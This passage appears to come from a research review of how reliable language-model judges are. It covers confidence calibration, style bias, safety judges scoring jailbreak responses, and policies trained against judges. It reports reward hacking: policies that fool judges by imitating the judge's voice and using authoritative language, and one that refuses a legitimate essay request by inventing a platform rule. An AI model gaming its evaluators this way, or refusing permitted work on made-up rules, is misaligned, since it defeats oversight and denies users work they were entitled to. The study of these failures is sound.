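JEV's accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower on the hard pairs than on the same-style pairs, but its average confidence was only 2.4 points lower. It was overconfident by about 2 points on the same-style pairs and by about 8 on the hard ones. GPT-6's accuracy fell by 1.7 points, but its confidence didn't fall.

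JEV made about 264 more errors on the hard pairs than on the same-style pairs, including 83 more at a confidence of 0.9 or above. Flagging verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would therefore have caught roughly two-thirds of the increase. GPT-6 made only about 50 more errors, but about 30 of those were at 0.9 or above. Style misleads GPT-6 much less often than JEV, but when it does, GPT-6's confidence is less likely to fall below 0.9.

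Averaging JEV's probabilities over both orders helped a little, giving an AUROC of 0.839 on the same-style pairs and 0.764 on the hard ones. The next table gives JEV's errors at high confidence after averaging.

| JEV's confidence | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to just under 0.99 | 12 of 435 (2.8%) | 20 of 385 (5.2%) | 52 of 366 (14.2%) |
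| 0.99 or above | 2 of 474 (0.4%) | 5 of 454 (1.1%) | 5 of 354 (1.4%) |
| All at 0.90 or above | 14 of 909 (1.5%) | 25 of 839 (3.0%) | 57 of 720 (7.9%) |

When JEV's confidence was 0.9 or above, its error rate was 1.5% on the easy pairs and 7.9% on the hard ones. A threshold of 0.99 would have excluded nearly all of the hard-pair errors, but it would also have set aside about three-quarters of the 1,500 hard pairs. The five errors that remained are too few to estimate the error rate precisely (the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 3%), and the researchers examined this threshold after seeing the results.

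#### Where style had its effect

Most of the effect came from chat prompts. When each pair was judged in a single order, JEV's accuracy on chat fell from 87.7% on same-style pairs to 68.2% on hard ones. GPT-6's fell from 86.8% to 77.4%, a much larger drop than its overall one. On maths, GPT-6 scored about 96% on both kinds of pairs. On harmful requests that a model should refuse, neither judge's accuracy fell by as much as a percentage point.

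A likely reason is that a judge can check a calculation however the answer is laid out, but must know the facts to find an error in a chat answer. The same difficulty may explain why judges were near chance on general prose without a source. Li and colleagues don't report confidence separately for each kind of prompt, so we don't know whether GPT-6 became less sure on the hard chat pairs.

The English version of Laya, the small open-weight judge, was confidently wrong far more often. Its accuracy on the hard pairs was 34.2%, and 241 of the 267 verdicts it gave with a confidence of 0.9 or above were wrong. The AUROC was 0.354, so its confidence tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. On the easy pairs, where style favours the right answer, only 34 of its 200 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above were wrong, so a test on easy pairs alone would have made its confidence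 look informative.

### Answers that argue their case

A wrong answer can also try to persuade the judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A model wrote a neutral explanation of the correct answer and a forceful argument for a false one, under the same word limit. The same model then judged which was correct. The researchers recorded its token-probability confidence and a stated rating from 1 to 5, multiplied the two after rescaling the rating, and computed

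weighted error rate = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

Suppose 30 of 100 verdicts are wrong. If the judge's confidence is 0.9 on every verdict, the weighted rate is 0.30, the same as the ordinary error rate. If its confidence is 0.9 on right verdicts and 0.6 on wrong ones, the weighted rate is 18/81, or about 0.22. A weighted rate well below the ordinary one means the judge's confidence is lower, on average, when it is wrong.

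By contrast, the five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, usually had higher confidence in right verdicts than in wrong ones, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities or stated by the model. As the answers grew longer, a small Llama model and Qwen 14B became less sure of their wrong choices. Phi-4, one of the largest models tested, kept stating fairly high confidence when it was wrong.

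These models are small and old by current standards. The experiment also had no plainly written version of the false answers, so it can't show how much the persuasive writing itself changed the judges' confidence.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that language models tended to report higher confidence when rating the kinds of fallacy they considered more logical, such as appeals to nature and to tradition. People often rated hasty generalizations as fairly logical too, but with lower confidence. The comparison is between kinds of fallacy, so it doesn't show that a model was more confident in each individual mistake.

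### Responses that attacks produce

Safety researchers use judges to measure how often an attack gets a model to comply with a harmful request. The judge marks each response as harmful or harmless, but a response that seems to comply without providing what was requested can mislead it. If the judge marks that response as harmful, it counts a failed attack as a success.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on such responses, using 6,642 human labels. The researchers used five methods to submit 100 harmful requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One method submitted the request unchanged, and the others searched for a way past the model's refusal. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled only those it marked as harmful. They rated each from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful.

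The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses among those StrongREJECT flagged, so StrongREJECT was right about only 22% of them. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but it also reports fewer responses at each higher rating, which fits the counts.

Four other judges then classified 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the response. When the request was unchanged, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on responses from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

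The researchers contrast these results with earlier studies, which reported that judges agreed closely with people. But the difference doesn't measure the effect of the attacks, because StrongREJECT had already flagged every response. That removed the plain refusals that most judges would get right and left a large share of deceptive cases. Some of the lowest accuracies were also on unchanged requests, which involve no attempt to get past a refusal.

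#### What further optimization changed

The researchers also tracked the responses as the attacks were refined. People's ratings of harmfulness stayed about the same, and the judges' scores did not consistently rise. The judges' accuracy fluctuated or stayed flat rather than steadily falling, even though one method used a judge's score to guide its search. These results are limited because, at every stage, the study included only responses that StrongREJECT rated as harmful.

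Trying many responses had a clearer effect. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 63% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 responses per request. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were harmful.

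#### Whether the judges were confident

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports how well the scores of one judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless responses by Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. The paper doesn't test whether the judges' confidence was calibrated, and this AUROC doesn't measure how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones. But separation was poor at nearly every threshold, so even JailJudge's most extreme scores were probably a weak guide to which verdicts to trust.

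Agreement among the judges didn't solve the problem, because on several of the requests they were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same with judges that score responses against a rubric. On 82 of JEV's 84 confident errors, the median answer of three language-model judges was the same as JEV's, though in some of these cases the label may be wrong.

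In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used token probabilities to measure the confidence of nine safety judges on responses produced by attacks. One of the judges was Llama Guard 3, which the later study also used. Its ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.37 depending on which of ten models wrote the responses, compared with an average of 0.24 on four public benchmarks. The ECE of MD-Judge, the best calibrated judge on those benchmarks, ranged from 0.14 to 0.26, compared with an average of 0.11.

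Llama Guard 3's calibration may not have worsened, because dividing the responses among ten models leaves fewer in each group, which inflates ECE. The evidence of worse calibration is stronger for MD-Judge, whose ECE was above its benchmark average for all ten models. These are older judges, and neither study shows how well calibrated the strongest current ones are on such responses.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

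A fixed test set covers only ways of misleading a judge that its designers already know. RM-Bench varies length and formatting because earlier research had shown that both can sway judges. A judge may pass that test and still favour answers that cite an authority.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many judges wrongly approved some responses that had no real content, and that majority voting did not reliably prevent this. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) reports question-answering experiments in which small changes to the input lowered average stated confidence by up to 30%, even though the input's meaning stayed the same.

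A test can also miss a known weakness that is rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a feature that makes the judge give a wrong verdict with high confidence. A random sample of 500 answers has a 95% chance of containing no such answer. The test would then not show what happens if a policy learns to produce that feature during training.

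## Tracking the judge's confidence while a policy is trained against it

A judge's calibration is measured as an average over a particular set of answers. Training a policy against the judge, or using the judge to pick the best of many answers, produces a different mix of answers. Both favour answers that the judge scores highly, and an answer can score high because it is right or because the judge overrates it.

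### How selection undoes calibration

Suppose a judge gives each answer a probability of being right, on 90 easy questions and 90 hard ones. Every answer to an easy question is right and gets 0.9. Every answer to a hard question is wrong, but one in nine still gets 0.9, and the rest get 0. If the policy answers each question once, about 100 answers get 0.9 and 90 of them are right, so the judge is perfectly calibrated.

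Now the same policy writes 16 answers to each question, the same judge scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n selection with n = 16). On a hard question, all 16 answers are wrong, and the chance that at least one of them scores 0.9 is 1 − (8/9)¹⁶, or about 85%. The user therefore keeps a wrong answer scored 0.9 on about 76 of the hard questions, so only 90 of the 166 kept answers with that score (54%) are right.

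This happens because the judge was calibrated only on average across the questions. If 90% of the answers the judge scored 0.9 were right on each question, keeping the best of several independent answers would do no harm. An ordinary calibration test pools the questions, so a judge can pass it in either case.

Reinforcement learning also changes the policy. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to one question. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. In the example, all the answers to an easy question get 0.9, so the policy learns nothing from them. On a hard question, if the judge overrates one answer in a group of eight, giving it 0.9 and the others 0, that answer is about 0.79 above the average. The policy therefore learns from this judge only when the judge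 overrates an answer.

Real questions are rarely this extreme. Many groups contain both right and wrong answers, and a judge that usually ranks the right ones higher will also train the policy to answer correctly. Researchers have to measure which effect is stronger.

### Small policies on grade-school maths

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tracked a recalibrated reward while training two policies against it. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and the prompt asked whether the final answer was correct. Wang converted the difference between the judge's logits for "Yes" and "No" into a probability with Platt scaling, fitted on 4,000 answers that the policies wrote before training. This probability was the reward for 150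 to 250 steps of GRPO, and the judge and the Platt map stayed fixed throughout.

For each policy and judge, Wang set a threshold that 80% of the policy's right answers passed before training. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that pass this threshold. The table shows the results for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of 200 held-out problems before training. "Separation" is the chance that a right answer from the untrained policy scores higher than a wrong one.

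| Judge | Separation before training | False-positive rate before training | False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.161 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.265 | 0.86 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.282 | 0.76 | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.89 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.450 | 0.91 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.99 | 2% |
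| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.449 | 0.99 | 9% |

The false-positive rate rose with every judge, while held-out accuracy stayed flat or fell. The 1.5B policy showed the same pattern. With the 7B Qwen judge, the false-positive rate rose from 0.218 to 0.54 and the policy's accuracy stayed at 61%. With the 1.5B Qwen judge, the policy's accuracy fell to 43%. Across all 12 pairings, average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points at any stage.

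These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always writes the most likely next token. The accuracy of the randomly sampled training answers rose for a while in 11 of the 12 pairings. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the gain came mostly because sampling became less random, so the policy gave its greedy answer more often.

To check how much of the lack of progress was due to the judge, Wang repeated the training with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it could learn from the same training setup when the reward was reliable. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance. Its flat accuracy under the best judges may therefore be poor evidence of the judges' quality, but the sharp falls under the weak ones are harder to attribute to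 other causes.

#### What the accepted wrong answers looked like

At step 57, the 1.5B policy answered a question about three people's drawings. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave this answer a reward of 0.82.

On another problem, about city populations, the 0.5B policy wrote two wrong answers before training, and the 3B judge gave them 0.15 and 0.32. At step 22, the policy wrote a third wrong answer, which included the line "3 * 2000 - 500 = 550", and the judge gave it 0.68.

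Wang and a language-model agent read 220 answers that the judge had accepted but the automatic check had marked wrong. A few were actually correct. The most common first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 answers), followed by faulty arithmetic (54) and a misread quantity (28). Nearly all 220 answers were fluent, ordinary-looking solutions, and in most pairings they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected. A test that varied only length and formatting would not have revealed that the judge accepts such answers.

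#### What an accepted answer is worth

This illustration is based on Wang's figures. Early in training, about 22 of every 100 answers sampled from the 0.5B policy are right. If the 3B judge accepts 80% of the right answers, it accepts 17.6 of them. At a false-positive rate of 0.265, it also accepts 20.7 of the 78 wrong answers, so 46% of the accepted answers are right. At a rate of 0.86, it accepts 67.1 wrong answers, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops to 21%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, that share would be only 25% at the higher rate.

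The illustration keeps the policy's accuracy at 22%, although it changed during the real runs. Wang's held-out results don't need that assumption to give an upper limit on the share of accepted answers that were right. Before training, the 3B judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers and 33% of all answers were right, so at most 58% of the accepted answers were right. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 91% and 25% of all answers were right, so at most 27% of the accepted answers were right.

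However, the judge could accept an answer with low confidence, because the threshold in this pairing was only 0.24. Wang prints one randomly chosen accepted error from each of the 12 pairings. Their rewards ranged from 0.29 to 0.88, and seven were above 0.5. A user who kept only answers with rewards of 0.9 or above might have avoided many of the accepted errors, but Wang doesn't report how many right answers would have passed that threshold, or how many wrong ones would have passed it later in training.

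#### Whether a better judge helps

Judges that separated right from wrong answers better before training usually ended up accepting fewer wrong ones. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between separation and how far the false-positive rate rose towards 1 was −0.69. Within each model family, the larger judge did better. Across families, size was a poor predictor: the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with false-positive rates of 0.47, 0.76 and 0.89.

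In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger advantage in ability over its policy was fooled sooner. This counts against the alternative view that the gap in ability determines how soon a judge is fooled. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

### When a model judges its own answers

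In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K question, judged them without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou stopped the policy from reasoning before it answered, to keep its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20.

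A pass required a correctness score of at least 0.5. After training, at most 22% of passed answers were right, so their scores, read as probabilities, were at least 28 points too high on average. The judge was already badly overconfident before training, when the same calculation gives at least 21 points. Both figures are minimums, so the true increase may be larger than 7 points.

When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer instead of the judge's verdicts, accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the large gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed. The judge's reward, not the training method, had therefore caused the gap to grow.

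#### The bound on the gap

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the false-positive rate and m the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The pass rate is a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

With an accuracy of 0.20, the gap can't exceed 0.80, and Zhou measured 0.74. When the policy could reason first, its accuracy was 0.84 before training, so the limit was 0.16, and the measured gap was 0.09. For any judge, the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. False approval is therefore most worth checking for when the policy is usually wrong, since that leaves far more room for it than when the policy is usually right, even with the same judge.

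#### Other judges and panels

The policy's wrong answers also misled judges that were not used in training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B and from 57% to 77% for Qwen3-14B. A strict panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, which accepted an answer only when all three judges did, passed 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% over three runs. The judges' errors are correlated, as they are on ordinary test sets, and training produced answers that all three overrated.

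By the end of training with this panel as the reward, the panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41%, and a 14B judge outside the panel accepted 85%, up from 56%.

Selection alone had a similar effect. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them itself. Choosing a program the judge rated highly from all 16, instead of taking one at random, raised the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true success rate from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

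#### Making the judge answer first

According to Zhou, a judge anchors on the answer it is shown and rates how plausible that answer looks. When told to solve the problem itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a set of 128 questions. The rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept the candidate answer only if the two matched.

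If the judge reaches its answer independently of the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems when it could reason, which gives a limit of about 7%. The false-positive rate of 71.9% is far above this, so the judge that was told to solve the problem first can't have been doing so independently.

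Zhou also used a version in which the judge writes its own answer without seeing the candidate's, and a program compares the two. When this version served as the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

The remedy works only if the judge can solve the task and a program can compare the answers. On the programming problems, writing a solution first reduced the gap for an 8B judge from 0.38 to 0.23 but raised it for the 1.7B judge from 0.59 to 0.64. In a repeat of the self-play experiment with a Gemma policy, some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning, because the judge that solved the problem blind could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the one that saw the candidate could write 256. Inflation appeared in only three of the repeat's five runs, so it isn't inevitable.

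### Larger models and reasoning judges

Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and Wang's judges answered in a single word. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that reasoned before its verdict. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in the answer's favour, so the policy was trained directly on a self-consistency estimate of the judge's confidence.

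The average reward rose while the policy's accuracy peaked early and then fell, so the judge moved towards overconfidence on average. Its verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The policy learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its answers contained them. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to 50 words, the decline came sooner.

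The proposed remedy is a critic, a second copy of the policy that writes a short argument against each answer before the judge votes and is rewarded with the share of votes the answer loses. With the critic, the judge's correlation with the truth lasted much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The critic's critiques needed a word limit, because without one it learned to win by writing long ones.

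#### A reasoning judge that the policy still fooled

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with and without reasoning on general requests, which have no answer key. The gold standard was a large model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 judges learned to imitate it, and three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were then trained against these judges.

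Policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually got almost the maximum reward from those judges, while the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. This happened at every judge size, though it took longer with larger judges. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, so the policies appeared to improve.

The researchers then read more than 100 of the Llama-3.1-8B policy's responses, and all of them used the same strategy. When asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to be successful, for example, the policy refused. It wrote that platform rules forbade essays, added a fake end-of-response line, praised its own refusal and made up a rule to justify it. The gold-standard judge gave this response a 9. Rewriting the judge's prompt to warn against the strategy did not help. The strategy also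 worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's creative writing to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

Reasoning therefore changed which judges the policy could fool and made the failure harder to see. But policies trained against judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning still showed the usual pattern of rising rewards and falling gold-standard scores, as did policies trained against judges that wrote only about 43 tokens of reasoning.

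A test on fixed responses would not have predicted these results, because the 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more on such a test than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Liu and colleagues measured scores and agreement but not calibration, so we can't tell from the study whether the reasoning judges became less confident as the responses got stranger.

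### Penalizing uncertain scores

One reply to all this is that a user can subtract a penalty for uncertainty before choosing an answer. The uncertainty has to come from somewhere other than the reward, though. If the reward is the judge's probability p that the answer is right, then subtracting a multiple λ of its doubt gives

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

which rises with p. The answer with the highest p still wins, so the penalty changes nothing.

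Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a second network to estimate how unfamiliar a response is. They take the activations T from a middle layer of a conventional reward model and train a small network P to predict them on typical responses. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r, the new score is

r(x, y) − λ × ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The prediction error should be small for responses like those in the training set and large for unusual ones. Choosing by the reduced score is called pessimistic selection.

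The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy that generated up to 512 answers per question. The second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks were outside its training data. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers.

| Benchmark | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Reward and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, n = 512 |
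|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented nearly all of the decline and beat the reward model's best result alone. It needed informative activations; predicting a random network's output instead gave at most 74.9% at n = 512.

On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the penalty still helped, but ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar-looking answer worked best. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's failure on tasks unlike its training data. That is plausible, but it also means that the penalty was replacing a bad score on these benchmarks rather than correcting it.

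It isn't clear that unfamiliar answers are generally more likely to be wrong. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty for unfamiliarity moved it to 996th. The researchers think the answer looked unusual mainly because it left out the required answer format. Wang's accepted errors had no such visible sign. A solution that adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 looks much like a correct one, so the penalty might well not lower its rank.

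Yu and colleagues also used the method only for selection. A policy trained on the reduced score could learn to write wrong answers that look familiar, but they didn't test for this. They didn't test a language-model judge either.

### The missing calibration curve

None of these studies plots reliability diagrams at several stages of the same run, which would show how training affects the judge's confidence. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who calibrated their company's judge on other models' maths answers, come closest. They write that nobody before them had measured whether a reward stays calibrated on the policy's own answers during training.

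Their results are much better than Wang's. Over 100 steps, the judge's average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as the reward. Even in the run on hard problems, where the judge was overconfident, the judge scored 9% to 10% of wrong answers as probably right throughout, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit it.

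The judge is the most likely reason for the difference. It had 26 billion parameters, against 1.7 billion for the policy. It scored a right answer above a wrong one with probability 0.956, compared with at most 0.885 for Wang's judges. The training recipe also differed, with a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. One hundred steps would have been enough to reveal the problem with Wang's judges, but a stronger judge might fail only later. Each reward had only one run.

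Even this study only partly answers the main question. The ECE of 0.074 pools answers from the whole run, so a rise in calibration error towards the end might not show. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is available for each stage, but overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel out underconfidence at others.

| Study | Policy | Judge | Measured during training |
|---|---|---|---|
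| Wang | 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.6B to 8B, one-word verdict | False-positive rate at a fixed threshold, accuracy |
| Zhou | 1.7B to 14B | Usually the same model as the policy | Pass rate, false-positive rate, accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Average reward, correlation with the truth, accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B | 1.7B to 14B | Scores from the training judge and from a gold-standard judge |
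| Agnihotri and Kapoor | 1.7B | 26B | ECE over the whole run, average confidence minus accuracy |

The claim that training makes a judge's confident verdicts less reliable therefore rests mostly on false-positive rates and averages. A false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that score above a threshold, and Wang's threshold was as low as 0.24. The rate doesn't show whether those answers score 0.3 or 0.95, and a user with a threshold of 0.9 needs to know that.

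The small-model results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Kenton and colleagues saw the same direction with much larger models and a judge that reasons. But better judges deteriorated more slowly in three of the studies, and none of them tested the strongest current models as judges, so Wang's 0.86 doesn't estimate what would happen with GPT-6 as the judge. Wang's runs could at least show how calibration changes during training for small models. They saved 64 scored answers at every step, so each block of 50 steps has 3,200 answers with a reward and a label, which is plenty for a reliability diagram.

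## Deciding which verdicts to accept, escalate or leave undecided

A user accepts the verdicts above a confidence threshold and escalates the rest or leaves them undecided. The share accepted is called coverage.

### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a user runs the judge on labelled cases and counts how many verdicts meet each candidate threshold and how many of those are wrong. With a lower threshold, the user accepts more verdicts, but usually a larger share of them are wrong. The table shows this trade-off for a sequence of three judges (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo) that Jung and colleagues ran on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the responses of two models.

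| Target agreement with people | Agreement reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% |

Raising the target from 80% to 90% halves the permitted error rate, but it also cuts coverage from 72% to 32%.

The same threshold can give different results on different tasks. With a threshold of 0.9, Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdicts on 1,130 of 1,500 RewardBench pairs, and 20 of those verdicts (1.8%) were wrong. On JudgeBench, they accepted 123 of 350, and 7 of those (5.7%) were wrong.

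### When a ranking is enough

When a threshold is fitted on labelled cases, the confidences matter only for how they rank the verdicts. If a judge reported the square of every confidence, a fitted threshold of 0.9 would become 0.81 and accept the same verdicts. The score needn't be a probability. Li and colleagues also tried a conventional reward model as the first judge and accepted its choice when the two responses' scores differed by at least 4.

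Calibrated probabilities matter when the threshold comes from costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs C, a review costs c, and the reviewer is wrong with probability e. If the judge is right with probability p, accepting its verdict costs (1 − p)C on average and reviewing it costs c + eC, so the user should accept when

p > 1 − e − c/C

If a wrong verdict costs $2, a review costs $0.20 and the reviewer is always right, the confidence threshold for accepting a verdict without review is 0.90. If a judge reports 0.95 confidence in verdicts that are right only 80% of the time, those verdicts would pass the threshold, but accepting each one would cost $0.40 on average, twice the price of a review.

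If every case has the same costs, the user can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost on the labelled cases, which again needs only a ranking. This doesn't work when costs vary, because the threshold changes with the cost and a user can't collect a separate labelled sample for every possible cost. For example, a wrong verdict about a drug dose might cost $200, which raises the threshold to 0.999.

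Jung and colleagues set GPT-4-turbo's confidence threshold equal to the target agreement, which would be safe for a calibrated judge. The accepted verdicts reached a 90% target on summaries in 42% of 1,000 trials, and an 85% target on Chatbot Arena in 0.1% of trials.

### A guarantee for accepted verdicts

Choosing the lowest threshold whose measured error on labelled cases is within the limit can miss the target, because it favours thresholds that did well on those cases by chance. With GPT-4-turbo on the summaries, this method met the 90% target in only 47.5% of trials.

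Jung and colleagues replace the measured error rate with an upper bound. The user picks a permitted error rate α and a permitted chance of failure δ. The bound for each threshold is the highest true error rate that would still have at least a δ chance of producing as few errors as were observed. The user tests thresholds from high to low, stops at the first one whose bound exceeds α, and keeps the last one that passed.

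Here is an invented example with α and δ both at 10%.

| Threshold | Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Measured error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| 0.90 | 150 | 9 | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 16 | 8.0% | 11% |

The user keeps the threshold at 0.90 because, although the measured error rate at 0.85 is below 10%, the true rate could plausibly be higher than 10%. Testing also has to start at a threshold that accepts at least 22 cases, since with fewer the upper bound on the error rate stays above 10% even if there are no errors.

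Testing thresholds in a fixed order lets the user try many of them without increasing the chance of failure. The user can end up with a bad threshold only if the highest bad one passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is at most α.

Jung and colleagues divide δ equally among the judges in a sequence and fit each judge's threshold on the cases that earlier judges left undecided. With δ at 10%, the three judges met the 90% target on summaries in 90.8% of trials, with 55.7% coverage. On Chatbot Arena, they met the 85% target in 91.0% of trials, with 63.2% coverage, and GPT-4-turbo supplied only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. The sequence cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per pair when each judge used five simulated annotators, and 0.66 times as much when each used one.

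#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee concerns agreement with the human label, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the labellers share with the judge. It also requires new cases to come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this requirement by fitting the thresholds on responses from one group of models and applying them to responses from other models. The thresholds met every target in at least 90% of trials, as the first table in this section shows. However, the prompts and the labellers still came from the same site, and none of the models had been trained to get favourable verdicts from these judges.

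Jin and colleagues got much worse results on the HH-RLHF preference data, where the accepted verdicts missed an 85% target in all 1,000 trials when token probabilities were used as the confidence. They attribute this to confidence not rising steadily with agreement. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the argument for the fixed order holds even without a steady rise. An uneven curve should make the testing stop early and reduce coverage, but coverage was 58.6%. Failure in every trial, on random splits of one dataset, suggests that some other assumption didn't hold.

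### Searching for evidence before giving up

An undecided case may only need more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether short factual answers were correct. If a judge's token probabilities showed too much uncertainty, a program searched the web for the question and the judge tried again with the top three results. If the judge was still too uncertain, it returned no verdict. Each attempt had its own uncertainty threshold.

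The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers on four benchmarks of factual questions, with up to 20% of accepted verdicts allowed to be wrong.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, no search | Accuracy, search | Coverage, no search | Coverage, search if unsure | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71% | 84% | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 54% | 79% | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 44% | 88% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
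| HotpotQA | 58% | 76% | 5% | 74% | 30% |

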